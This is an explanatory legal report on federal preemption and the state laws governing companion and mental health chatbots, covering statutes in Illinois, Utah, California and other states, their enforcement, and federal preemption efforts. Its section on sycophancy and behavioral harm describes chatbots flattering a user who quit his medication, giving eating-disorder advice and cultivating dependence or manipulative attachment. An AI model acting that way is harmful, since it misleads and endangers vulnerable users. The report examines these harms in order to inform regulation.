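# Federal Preemption and the Regulation of Companion and Mental Health Chatbots

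## How federal law overrides state law, and which chatbots are at issue

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. A state cannot enforce a preempted law, and someone hurt by a product may lose the right to sue over it under state law. Preemption is a recurring issue in the regulation of drugs, medical devices, cars, banks and airlines. Since 2025 it has also been central to a debate about artificial intelligence. The state laws it could displace include those on chatbots that act as companions or therapists.

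By the end of 2025, Utah, Nevada, Illinois and New York all had laws on AI in mental health care or companionship, according to *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi 2026), a review of statutes and bills in those four states. Meanwhile, some federal policymakers sought to restrict state AI regulation. The Senate defeated one attempt in July 2025, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins 2025). That December, an executive order set up a Department of Justice task force to challenge state laws that impede federal AI priorities.

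### The forms of preemption

The Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when their own state's law conflicts with it. The clause does not specify when a federal law overrides a state law, so courts look for what Congress intended. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides preemption into express preemption and two kinds that courts infer.

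Express preemption is preemption written into the text of a federal statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier."

Conflict preemption arises when a party cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. The Supreme Court's stock illustration of impossibility involves avocados: if federal law banned those with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, nobody could lawfully sell one there. An example of obstruction is a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business with Burma, which the Court set aside because it interfered with the sanctions Congress had chosen. (Justices Thomas and Gorsuch would abandon the obstruction branch altogether, on the ground that it lets judges enforce purposes Congress never enacted. As of 2023 that was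 a minority view.)

Field preemption is the broadest form of preemption. It applies when courts infer that Congress has taken over a whole subject, and it invalidates even state laws that fully agree with federal law. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime to break a federal rule on carrying immigration papers.

For chatbots, field preemption currently looks like the least promising route. Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governing AI in Mental Health* that several federal agencies have partial authority over mental health AI, but no comprehensive framework coordinates them. The Supreme Court has declined to infer a preempted field even from some federal schemes that were comprehensive. Conflict preemption has a similar weakness because it requires a federal law for the state law to conflict with. The remaining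 route is express preemption, which depends heavily on a few words in the federal statute. The table draws on the cases that Adkins and colleagues collect.

| Words in the federal statute | How the Supreme Court has read them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "related to" a subject | Very broadly, though a remote connection is not enough | Airline law displaced state guidelines on fare advertising |
| "covering" the subject matter | More narrowly: federal rules must largely absorb the subject | Federal speed limits for trains blocked a claim about speed, while a claim about crossing warnings went ahead |
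| "in addition to, or different than" federal requirements | As a bar on extra state rules, even if a company could obey both sets | California's slaughterhouse rules fell |
| "requirements" | As including duties that people enforce through lawsuits, unless the context points elsewhere | A medical device law blocked injury claims |
| "a law or regulation" | In one boating statute, as covering only written enactments | Injury claims over boat safety survived |

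The Constitution also limits how Congress can preempt state law. Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not order states to stop legislating. Fu and Phillips-Robins read Supreme Court precedent to require that a bar on state laws come with a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. Adkins and colleagues describe a seemingly looser requirement, under which the preemption clause must work as a rule for private actors but can do so by giving them a right. The airline statute met that requirement even though Congress was deregulating, because it gave carriers a federal right to operate free of certain state controls. It is unclear whether the same reasoning would cover a statute that freed chatbot companies from state rules and put almost nothing in their place.

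Most preemption statutes set a federal standard in place of the state law they displace, and they differ in whether states may go beyond it. A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed. Under the federal law on electronic money transfers, for example, a stricter state law stands if it gives consumers more protection. A federal ceiling prevents states from adding stricter requirements, as the federal meat inspection law did when it preempted California's slaughterhouse rules. The same federal standard can be both a floor and a ceiling, in which case state rules must match it exactly. Aldhalimi argues for a federal floor in mental health AI that states could build on.

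Congress can also write a savings clause, which preserves specified kinds of state law or lawsuits despite preemption. Even with such a clause, a state claim can still be preempted. Under the federal car safety statute, meeting federal standards does not exempt anyone from liability at common law (the judge-made law behind most injury suits). The Supreme Court accepted that this language narrowed the statute's express preemption clause, but held in the same case that the injury claim was preempted because it conflicted with federal purposes.

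When a federal statute's text is unclear, states can invoke the presumption against preemption. This rule, from a 1947 case about grain warehouses, says courts should not read federal law to displace the states' historic powers unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest" purpose. The Supreme Court has applied the rule inconsistently. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute has an express preemption clause. By 2023 four federal appeals courts had agreed, while another still applied the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated. If Congress passes an express preemption clause, states defending chatbot laws probably cannot rely on the presumption.

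### When a jury verdict counts as a state requirement

A tort claim is a lawsuit under state law for compensation for harm, such as a claim that a maker designed a product badly or failed to warn of its dangers. Although a jury awards money to one person in one case, a verdict that a product should have carried a warning leaves the maker to choose between adding the warning and continuing to pay people who sue. Courts therefore tend to treat the duty behind the verdict as a state "requirement," much as if the legislature had ordered the warning.

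The Supreme Court recently applied preemption in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell alleged that using the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years had given him non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury found that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on the label and awarded him more than $1 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must approve pesticide labels, had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer and had approved the label without such a warning. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal requirements. The justices overturned the award by seven votes to two, relying in part on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 case about a nearly identical clause in medical device law.

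Durnell argued that his was a parallel claim, one that survives preemption because the state duty matches a federal one. He said Missouri and federal law both required adequate warnings. The Supreme Court said this comparison was far too general, because the EPA had decided the specific question of a cancer warning on this kind of product. The law firm Dechert expects the same reasoning to apply to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, which have similar federal statutes.

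No federal agency approves the replies of chatbots like ChatGPT in advance, the way the EPA approves pesticide labels. If Congress copied the pesticide clause into an AI statute, a company trying to block a verdict would still have to identify a federal requirement that the verdict contradicted. A broader clause, barring state "requirements" on AI whether or not they differ from federal ones, could block injured users' lawsuits even if no agency had ever examined the product.

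### The powers that states hold

States have a general authority, called the police power, to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government must instead rely on the specific powers the Constitution lists. Professional licensing, consumer protection and tort law developed under state authority, and chatbots that offer comfort or counsel raise questions under all three.

States control therapy through licensing. State boards decide who may practice as a psychologist or counselor and can discipline those who practice badly, so a state that wants to keep AI from acting as a therapist already has an agency and a body of law to build on. Aldhalimi contends that federal action "cannot displace that authority," which seems too strong. The presumption against preemption protects historic state powers from unintended displacement, but Congress can override it by stating its intent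 clearly.

The First Amendment sets a separate limit on licensing. In the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a Colorado counselor who used only talk therapy challenged a state ban on conversion therapy for minors, which tries to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Eight justices held that the ban, as applied to her, regulated speech according to its viewpoint, and that the lower courts had not examined it rigorously enough. The majority reasoned that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications and have not dictated a point of view. The ruling concerned one human counselor, but Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation* (2026) describes wider doubts about what licensing boards can do when a harmful practice consists of speech. A chatbot's output is also nearly all words. Under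 the majority's reasoning, a state rule about who may offer therapy is easier to defend than a rule about which opinions a therapist may express, and some chatbot rules will not fit clearly into either category.

Consumer protection law covers deception and unfair dealing, and state attorneys general usually enforce it. Much of it is generally applicable, meaning it covers AI along with everything else, and that breadth can help it survive preemption. In 2015 the Supreme Court let state antitrust claims proceed against natural gas pipelines, even though federal law occupied the neighboring field of wholesale gas sales, because the antitrust statute applied to all businesses, not just gas companies.

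Tort suits require neither a new statute nor an agency, and any damages go to the injured person. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to read Congress's silence as abolishing them. When a nuclear laboratory argued that federal safety law barred punitive damages over an employee's plutonium contamination, the justices found it "difficult to believe" that Congress would have removed every judicial remedy without saying so. *Chiles* also gives tort suits some protection. The Court distinguished malpractice suits from Colorado's ban because a malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty caused an actual injury, which leaves more room for protected speech.

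### Companion, mental health and general-purpose chatbots

A companion chatbot maintains a humanlike relationship with a user over time. Examples include Replika and Character.AI, which each have millions of active users. A mental health chatbot is offered by a company for therapy or counseling, or would reasonably be understood by a user to provide either. Companies offer general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, for any use, and people often turn to them for emotional support.

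The same chatbot can be a general-purpose assistant, something like a companion, and a source of mental health advice. A student might open ChatGPT for help with an essay, come back every night for a month to talk about a breakup, and then ask whether her panic attacks need treatment. Some companies combine these uses by design. xAI, for example, put a flirtatious companion character inside its general-purpose Grok app.

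Researchers tend to classify chatbots by how people use them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship as an AI companion, whatever its designer intended. Shumate and colleagues likewise define mental health AI to include any system that people use to deliver, facilitate or simulate mental health services. Much existing federal oversight instead depends on how a product is marketed, which is why "wellness" products often escape the rules for medical technology. A statute based on marketing would probably miss the student's conversations, while one based on use could cover nearly every large chatbot on the market.

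Use of these chatbots is common, particularly among young people. Knox and colleagues report that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, estimated in 2025 that 52% of US teenagers interacted with AI companions at least a few times a month. Fewer appear to seek mental health advice. Aldhalimi cites a survey of 1,058 US adolescents and young adults in which 13% had asked generative AI for such advice. Of that group, 65% did so monthly and 93% found the advice helpful. The evidence for adults is less precise. Shumate and colleagues put the number of people who use AI for companionship, emotional support or something like therapy in the tens of millions. They also cite an April 2025 *Harvard Business Review* report that therapy and companionship had become the most frequently mentioned uses of generative AI online. That report is based on what people post about,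 which may not match what most of them do.

### Sycophancy and behavioral harm

The 93% figure is hard to interpret because advice can feel helpful without being good. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests. If someone writes that he has stopped taking his medication and has never thought more clearly, a sycophantic chatbot congratulates him, and he may well rate the exchange highly.

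Sycophancy is one source of behavioral harm, meaning harm from how a chatbot treats a user in conversation. Behavioral harms include dependence, reinforced delusion and encouragement of self-harm. The most serious reports involve suicides that families or others have attributed in part to intense relationships with AI companions. These are allegations, and cause is difficult to establish in any single case. Knox and colleagues define harm as leaving the user or someone else worse off than they would be with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. They describe much of their account of how companions cause harm as hypotheses for others to test.

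When a pacemaker wire fractures, regulators have a part to examine and a moment when it failed, but harm from a chatbot can build up over a conversation, or over months of them, while no single reply looks alarming. Some failures do show up in one answer. Shumate and colleagues cite a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which generative AI tools produced harmful eating disorder content in 41% of 180 samples, including advice to hide uneaten food from parents. Counting harmful answers would not detect a user gradually becoming dependent on a chatbot.

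The harm also varies by user. Reassurance that steadies one person may confirm another's delusion, and companions adapt to each user's personality and tastes, which Knox and colleagues suggest may increase their influence. The product can also change after any review, because a company can update its model and alter how the chatbot treats every user at once, without users having to install anything. The company can even withdraw the product, which Knox and colleagues list as a potential source of harm because the user may lose something that felt like a relationship.

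In *Durnell*, the EPA had ruled on the exact wording of a label, which the manufacturer could not change without permission. Nothing that fixed exists for a chatbot's conduct, and most of the law that now applies to it is state law. If Congress preempted state AI laws, what oversight of these chatbots would disappear, and what would remain?

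## What the state chatbot laws require

Almost every state statute written for these chatbots dates from 2025 or 2026. Shumate and colleagues searched bills in all 50 states from January 2022 to May 2025 and found 143 that could affect AI in mental health. Only 28 explicitly addressed mental health. Twenty of the 143 had become law, in 11 states. Twelve states had no relevant bill, but three of them (Idaho, Oregon and Tennessee) have since passed chatbot laws.

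Most of the newer statutes are either therapy laws or companion laws. Therapy laws control who or what may provide mental health care, and what a company may claim about its product. Companion laws cover chatbots that simulate a relationship, and they set rules for particular situations, such as when a user mentions suicide or has been talking for three hours.

### Therapy laws

Illinois has the clearest ban. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, prohibits any person or company from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat, or improve someone's mental health. It exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. Rhode Island and Vermont have since adopted similar laws.

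The Illinois act also restricts clinicians. A psychologist may use AI for scheduling, billing or notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. These rules affect many psychologists. Aldhalimi cites an American Psychological Association survey of 1,742 psychologists in which 56% had used AI to assist their work at least once in the previous year. The act excludes physicians from its definition of a licensed professional, so a psychologist and a psychiatrist using the same tool with the same patient face different rules. It also has no exception for tools that the FDA has authorized as medical devices, so it treats them the same as untested tools.

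The Illinois act binds companies as well as clinicians, though Aldhalimi classes it as a law about clinicians. Aldhalimi warns that patients can leave the office and turn to an unregulated chatbot, which is true of general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as therapy, so the act probably does not protect a student who asks it whether her panic attacks need treatment.

Nevada's AB 406, in effect since July 2025, prohibits AI providers from claiming that their systems can deliver professional mental health care or presenting a chatbot as a therapist. It also bars them from supplying a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. This second rule probably does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that starts counseling a user, since it was not specifically programmed to do so. The law also limits how clinicians, including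 psychiatrists, use AI, and prohibits AI from doing the work of school counselors, psychologists and social workers.

Tennessee's SB 1580, passed in 2026, bars companies from advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. It resembles only the part of Nevada's law that covers marketing, so a company could perhaps sell a chatbot in Tennessee that Nevada forbids, as long as it called the chatbot a wellness coach.

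Utah allows mental health chatbots and regulates the companies that supply them. HB 452, in effect since May 2025, covers chatbots that hold conversations like those a person would have with a therapist, if the company presents the product as help for mental health or a reasonable user would take it that way. The company must disclose that the chatbot is AI before the first use, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. It may not sell users' identifiable health data. It must label any ads the chatbot delivers and may not use what people type to target ads.

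Those duties do not address whether the chatbot gives good advice. Utah addresses the quality of advice through an affirmative defense, which lets a company avoid liability by proving certain facts, even if the accusation is true. To qualify, the company must adopt and file a written policy on matters such as testing, the involvement of licensed clinicians, and what happens when a user is in danger. Aldhalimi argues that this makes the clinical safeguards voluntary in practice. The law also does not define meaningful clinical involvement, so a company might qualify for the defense with very little input from a therapist.

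New York legislators have considered a therapy bill much like Illinois's, with fines of up to $50,000 per violation. It was still pending when Aldhalimi's review appeared in July 2026.

### Why counts of "therapy bans" differ

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but the rules it calls bans are quite different. Illinois prohibits providing therapy without a licensed professional, while Tennessee prohibits claiming that an AI system is a licensed professional. Tennessee should therefore not be on the list if "ban" is read strictly.

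On a loose reading, the list is too short because it omits California, whose AB 489 (2025) bars AI products from using terms that falsely imply a licensed health professional is providing the care. Tennessee did something similar. Nevada is hard to place under either reading because its ban on supplying a product depends on what the developer programmed it to do.

Academic reviews give other counts because they measure different things. Shumate and colleagues counted 20 enacted laws, including general AI statutes that merely affect mental health tools. Only six of the 143 bills in their review restricted AI systems from posing as clinicians or simulating a license. Aldhalimi examined four states, chosen because they acted early, and sorted them by whether they regulate clinical practice, the consumer product or both. Nevada and New York count as hybrids, although New York had not passed its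 clinical provisions.

None of the four therapy laws described above stops an ordinary chatbot from talking with a depressed person about depression, a fact that the word "ban" obscures.

### Companion laws

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. It applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI at the start of an interaction and again every three hours if the conversation continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help. These duties protect adults as well as children.

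California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, has a broader definition than New York's law, covering systems that give humanlike responses and are capable of meeting a user's social needs across multiple interactions. Under New York's law, OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship, even if a user confides in it every night. That argument is weaker in California, because SB 243 does not require that a system be designed for that purpose.

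The duties in SB 243, as enacted in 2025, depend on who is using the chatbot:

- For every user, the operator needs a published protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.
- An adult must receive a notice that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.
- A user whom the operator *knows* to be a minor must receive the notice regardless, along with a reminder every three hours to take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

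From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. The total will not show whether users called the crisis line or how the chatbot behaved in the weeks before a referral.

Crisis duties were unusual until recently. Only eight of the 143 bills that Shumate and colleagues studied required planning for suicidal thoughts or threats. By May 2026, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington had passed their own companion chatbot laws, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Republicans control two of these states and Democrats control the other two. MultiState found that bills across the country combined crisis duties with AI disclosures, limits on sexual content for minors, and rules against simulating romance with children.

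Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027, intervenes most directly in how a chatbot behaves. It requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is AI, and every hour for minors. For minors it also bars manipulative engagement techniques, meaning ways of drawing a user into an emotional relationship or prolonging one. Examples include excessive praise meant to build attachment, acting hurt when a child tries to leave, and encouraging isolation from family. A reminder that the chatbot is software leaves its manner unchanged, whereas a company that takes the Washington rule seriously may have to retrain or reprogram its model. (How far such a rule could reach sycophancy is a separate question.)

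In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have tightly restricted minors' access to companion chatbots. He said the bill could in effect have banned most chatbot use by young people, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that critics believed the bill would require factually accurate responses, leaving companies and regulators to decide what counts as fact. Newsom promised to work on another children's bill in 2026.

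On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, which adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots and requires operators to undergo independent child safety audits. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that two other laws from the same session, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a state-recognized system for auditing AI. An audit could catch gradual harms that a disclosure rule misses, but only if the auditor examines long conversations as well as single replies.

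### Who enforces the laws

The last column of the table refers to a private right of action, which is a right to sue that the statute itself grants. Someone who cannot sue under one of these statutes may still have a tort claim.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Penalty or remedy | Enforcer | Can individuals sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 | Anyone offering therapy; licensed clinicians other than physicians | No therapy without a licensed professional; limits on clinicians' use of AI | Up to $10,000 per violation | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | No |
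| Nevada AB 406 | AI providers, clinicians, public schools | No claims to provide care; no systems programmed to provide it | Up to $15,000 per violation by a provider | Division of Public and Behavioral Health; licensing boards for clinicians | No |
| Utah HB 452 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | AI disclosure; limits on data sales and advertising | Up to $2,500 per violation | Division of Consumer Protection | No |
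| New York companion law | Operators of AI companions | Suicide protocol; AI reminders | Up to $15,000 per day | Attorney general | No |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Suicide protocol; AI notices; extra duties for known minors | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Injured users | Yes |
| Washington HB 2225 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis protocol; AI reminders; no manipulative engagement of minors | Remedies under the state Consumer Protection Act | Attorney general and injured users | Yes |
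| Oregon SB 1546 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis protocol; AI notices; extra duties for minors | Damages | Injured users | Yes |

The maximum fines are difficult to compare. A company that broke New York's law every day for a year would face at most about $5.5 million, which is small for a leading AI developer but could put a startup out of business. In Illinois, Nevada and Utah, the total depends on what counts as one violation. If each affected user counts separately, a maximum of $2,500 per violation can add up to a very large fine, but if releasing a noncompliant chatbot counts as a single violation, the company would owe at most $2,500.

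Public enforcement also depends on which agency is responsible. Nevada assigns it to officials with mental health expertise, while Utah and New York rely on consumer protection offices. Aldhalimi doubts that licensing boards, made up largely of practicing clinicians and members of the public, have the technical knowledge to judge whether a use of AI breaks the law. Attorneys general have lawyers but limited budgets. *Six states, one playbook*, a Transformer article on similar state chatbot bills, quotes a remark that in many states the attorney general "frequently has to ask for money."

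A private right of action avoids both problems, but legislators grant it sparingly. About a fifth of the bills that Shumate and colleagues reviewed created one for harms from AI. California's SB 1119 gives one to "a child who suffers an actual harm," or to a parent or guardian acting for the child. WilmerHale notes that every other AI and privacy bill in its survey of that session left enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general. Because the right exists only through the statute, families would lose it if federal law displaced SB 1119.

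### California's vetoed therapy bill

California nearly added a therapy law to its companion laws in 2026. Senator Steve Padilla, who also wrote SB 243, introduced the bill, SB 903, in January. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists its sponsors as associations of psychologists, marriage and family therapists, and behavioral health providers.

The official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) show how the bill changed. The early version would have prohibited anyone from providing or offering therapy, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. Legislators removed this provision, which was essentially the Illinois ban. The final version prohibited companies from *advertising* psychotherapy delivered through companion chatbots, which is closer to Tennessee's approach. It also barred any person or company from letting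 AI make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions without a licensed professional's review and approval. Patients would have had to consent before AI recorded a session or screened them for therapy. Licensing boards and other state agencies would have enforced these rules.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) attributes the bill to concern about overreliance on "AI therapists" without clinical oversight while the mental health system is overburdened. In a California State Senate press release, the head of the state psychological association said that a chatbot cannot supply the judgment and accountability that psychotherapy requires. The association represents psychologists, whose work the bill would have protected from competition, though this does not make the argument wrong.

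The bill also had critics in health care. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* listed the association as opposed to an earlier version unless legislators amended it. The Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, supported the bill only if legislators changed it.

Few legislators shared these doubts by the end. The Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate approved the final text by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Newsom vetoed it on September 30. His reasons may differ from the opponents' objections and from his reasons for vetoing AB 1064 a year earlier, which concerned children's access to companions. The veto left California with two companion laws and a rule against implying that AI holds a health care license, but no requirement that a clinician approve an AI system's therapeutic decisions.

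### How companies have shaped the definitions

Companies have concentrated on the statutes' definitions because these determine which products and users are covered. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that Google was helping to draft state chatbot laws while pushing for loopholes. She found that technology companies more broadly were trying to write safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. Her report featured Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

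State bills differ on how sure a company must be that a user is a child. Transformer found that a Hawaii bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty," while an Arizona bill covered only "an account holder who is a minor." Under the Arizona wording, a 14-year-old who uses a free chatbot without registering would get none of the protections for minors, even if her age was obvious from the conversation. One critic called such provisions a "technical loophole." The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objected to them, but on different grounds.

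SB 243 has a similar weakness because its special duties for minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reported that one group criticized the bill's late exemptions for video games and smart speakers. By then two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, supported SB 243 as an alternative to the stricter AB 1064. TechNet, another trade group, still opposed both. Companies can reasonably prefer the milder of two bills, so this support does not prove that SB 243 lacks substance. It gives injured users a right to sue, which New York's law does not.

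Tech Oversight makes the same accusation about Colorado's 2026 legislation in *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*. But the group exists to campaign against large technology companies, and a bill's text is better evidence than its list of supporters.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes that federal law require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, ban gamified rewards for minors, and mandate "pause-and-direct" protocols for questions about self-harm. Several of these proposals overlap with existing state requirements. A company could accept all of these duties and still benefit greatly if the law's definition of a covered chatbot excluded its most popular product.

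## The federal proposals and which state laws each would remove

Congress has not enacted any of the proposals to override state AI laws, so the state chatbot statutes still stand. A moratorium that failed in 2025 would have blocked nearly every state rule written specifically for AI, while a House draft from June 2026 would block only rules on how companies develop models. Much of the dispute over that draft is about whether a rule on how a chatbot treats people counts as a rule on how a company develops it.

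### The moratorium of 2025

Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget package, would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it covered state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that facilitate AI. The House version also exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI like other systems with comparable functions. An ordinary consumer protection act could have qualified for that exemption. New York's companion law and California's SB 243 would not have qualified because they regulate only chatbots, and no federal chatbot rule would have replaced them.

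In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cosponsored a compromise that cut the period to five years. It spared some state laws, including those on children's online safety, if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have used that condition to challenge almost any children's chatbot law. Blackburn soon turned against the compromise. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, quotes her warning that it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives."

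On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection but describes persistent pressure to centralize authority over AI. The next attempt at preemption, which did not require a vote, came within six months.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on December 11, 2025. The order cannot itself preempt a state statute, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws, and a president's instructions to federal departments are none of these. A president can sometimes issue binding rules under power granted by Congress, but this order cites no statute that lets a president cancel state AI laws. It also creates no right that a company could enforce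 in court. An operator sued under SB 243 therefore cannot use the order as a defense.

The order can direct federal agencies to sue states, withhold money and write policies. It first gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force "whose sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The task force must rely on existing law, and may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

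The Justice Department has since taken xAI's side against two states. In April 2026 it moved to join the company's lawsuit over a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination," the only state AI law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional disparities by race or sex. This constitutional objection is not a preemption claim and has no obvious application to a suicide protocol. The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's announcement did not mention the task force, though the order may well have prompted the move.

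The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which produce fake nude images of people. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported in August that the department had filed in support of xAI while a federal judge considered whether to block the law. (The department has also created a newer AI task force. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.)

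The order's other directions have produced less, partly because several depend on a list of "onerous" state laws that the Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to compile. Commerce had still not released the list when Jenner & Block wrote about the Colorado case. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A chatbot company might cite the second category to challenge California's requirement for annual reports on crisis referrals.

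That delay also leaves the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) without a deadline. The order directs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws, but the 90-day period for doing so begins only when Commerce publishes its list.

States on the list would lose only their "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, meaning money for purposes other than building internet networks. Agencies must also consider whether they can attach conditions to other discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could then have to promise not to enforce it while the grant lasted. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in June, said the White House had given no sign of withholding money or suing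 a state under the order. By then, however, the department had joined the Colorado suit against a state AI law, without publicly linking the suit to the order.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also had a March 11 deadline, for a policy statement on when federal law against deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July on a federal proposal that named Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed. The deception theory fits most chatbot statutes poorly, because a company can tell users that they are talking to software, or give them the number of a crisis line, without making a true answer false.

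### The child safety exception

The order's exception for "child safety protections" appears in the section that directs White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress. It bars them from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety. The order's text does not apply the exception to the task force, the Commerce list or the funding conditions, so the Justice Department could challenge Washington's rule against manipulating minors without violating the order.

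According to the Associated Press, the White House said it would not target state laws that seek to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. That assurance is broader than the written exception because it also covers adults, but it does not bind the government. The later filing against Minnesota's nudify ban, which many people would call a consumer protection law, suggests that states should not rely too heavily on the assurance.

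MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* found that the administration had in practice concentrated on bills about frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, while letting states go ahead with child protections for chatbots. In Tennessee, for example, State Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, introduced a bill on both subjects and told a committee in March 2026 about families harmed by companion chatbots. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment that removed the frontier model rules.

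Missouri faced a more direct financial threat, as critics of a broad AI liability bill warned that it could cost the state $900 million in federal broadband money. MultiState also reports that frontier model bills in Utah, Nebraska and Florida stalled or changed after federal pressure. Because bills stall for many reasons, the evidence that pressure made the difference is strongest in Tennessee, where the sponsor reversed course. Colorado's case is even harder to interpret. Jenner & Block reported that the state agreed not to enforce its law against xAI while a court considered the company's request to block it. Colorado later repealed the law, but the sequence does not show that the lawsuit caused the repeal.

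The order has not stopped states from legislating. The Associated Press found that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including bills by Republicans. But the order may have changed what they propose. A legislator who wants to avoid a fight with Washington now has a reason to limit a chatbot bill to minors, even if adults face the same risk.

### The White House framework and "generally applicable" laws

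On March 20, 2026, the White House published its recommendations to Congress in the *National Policy Framework* (2026). The central recommendation is that Congress "should preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens." The framework has no legal force. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) that state laws remain in effect until Congress acts, and that any bill would need Democratic votes to pass.

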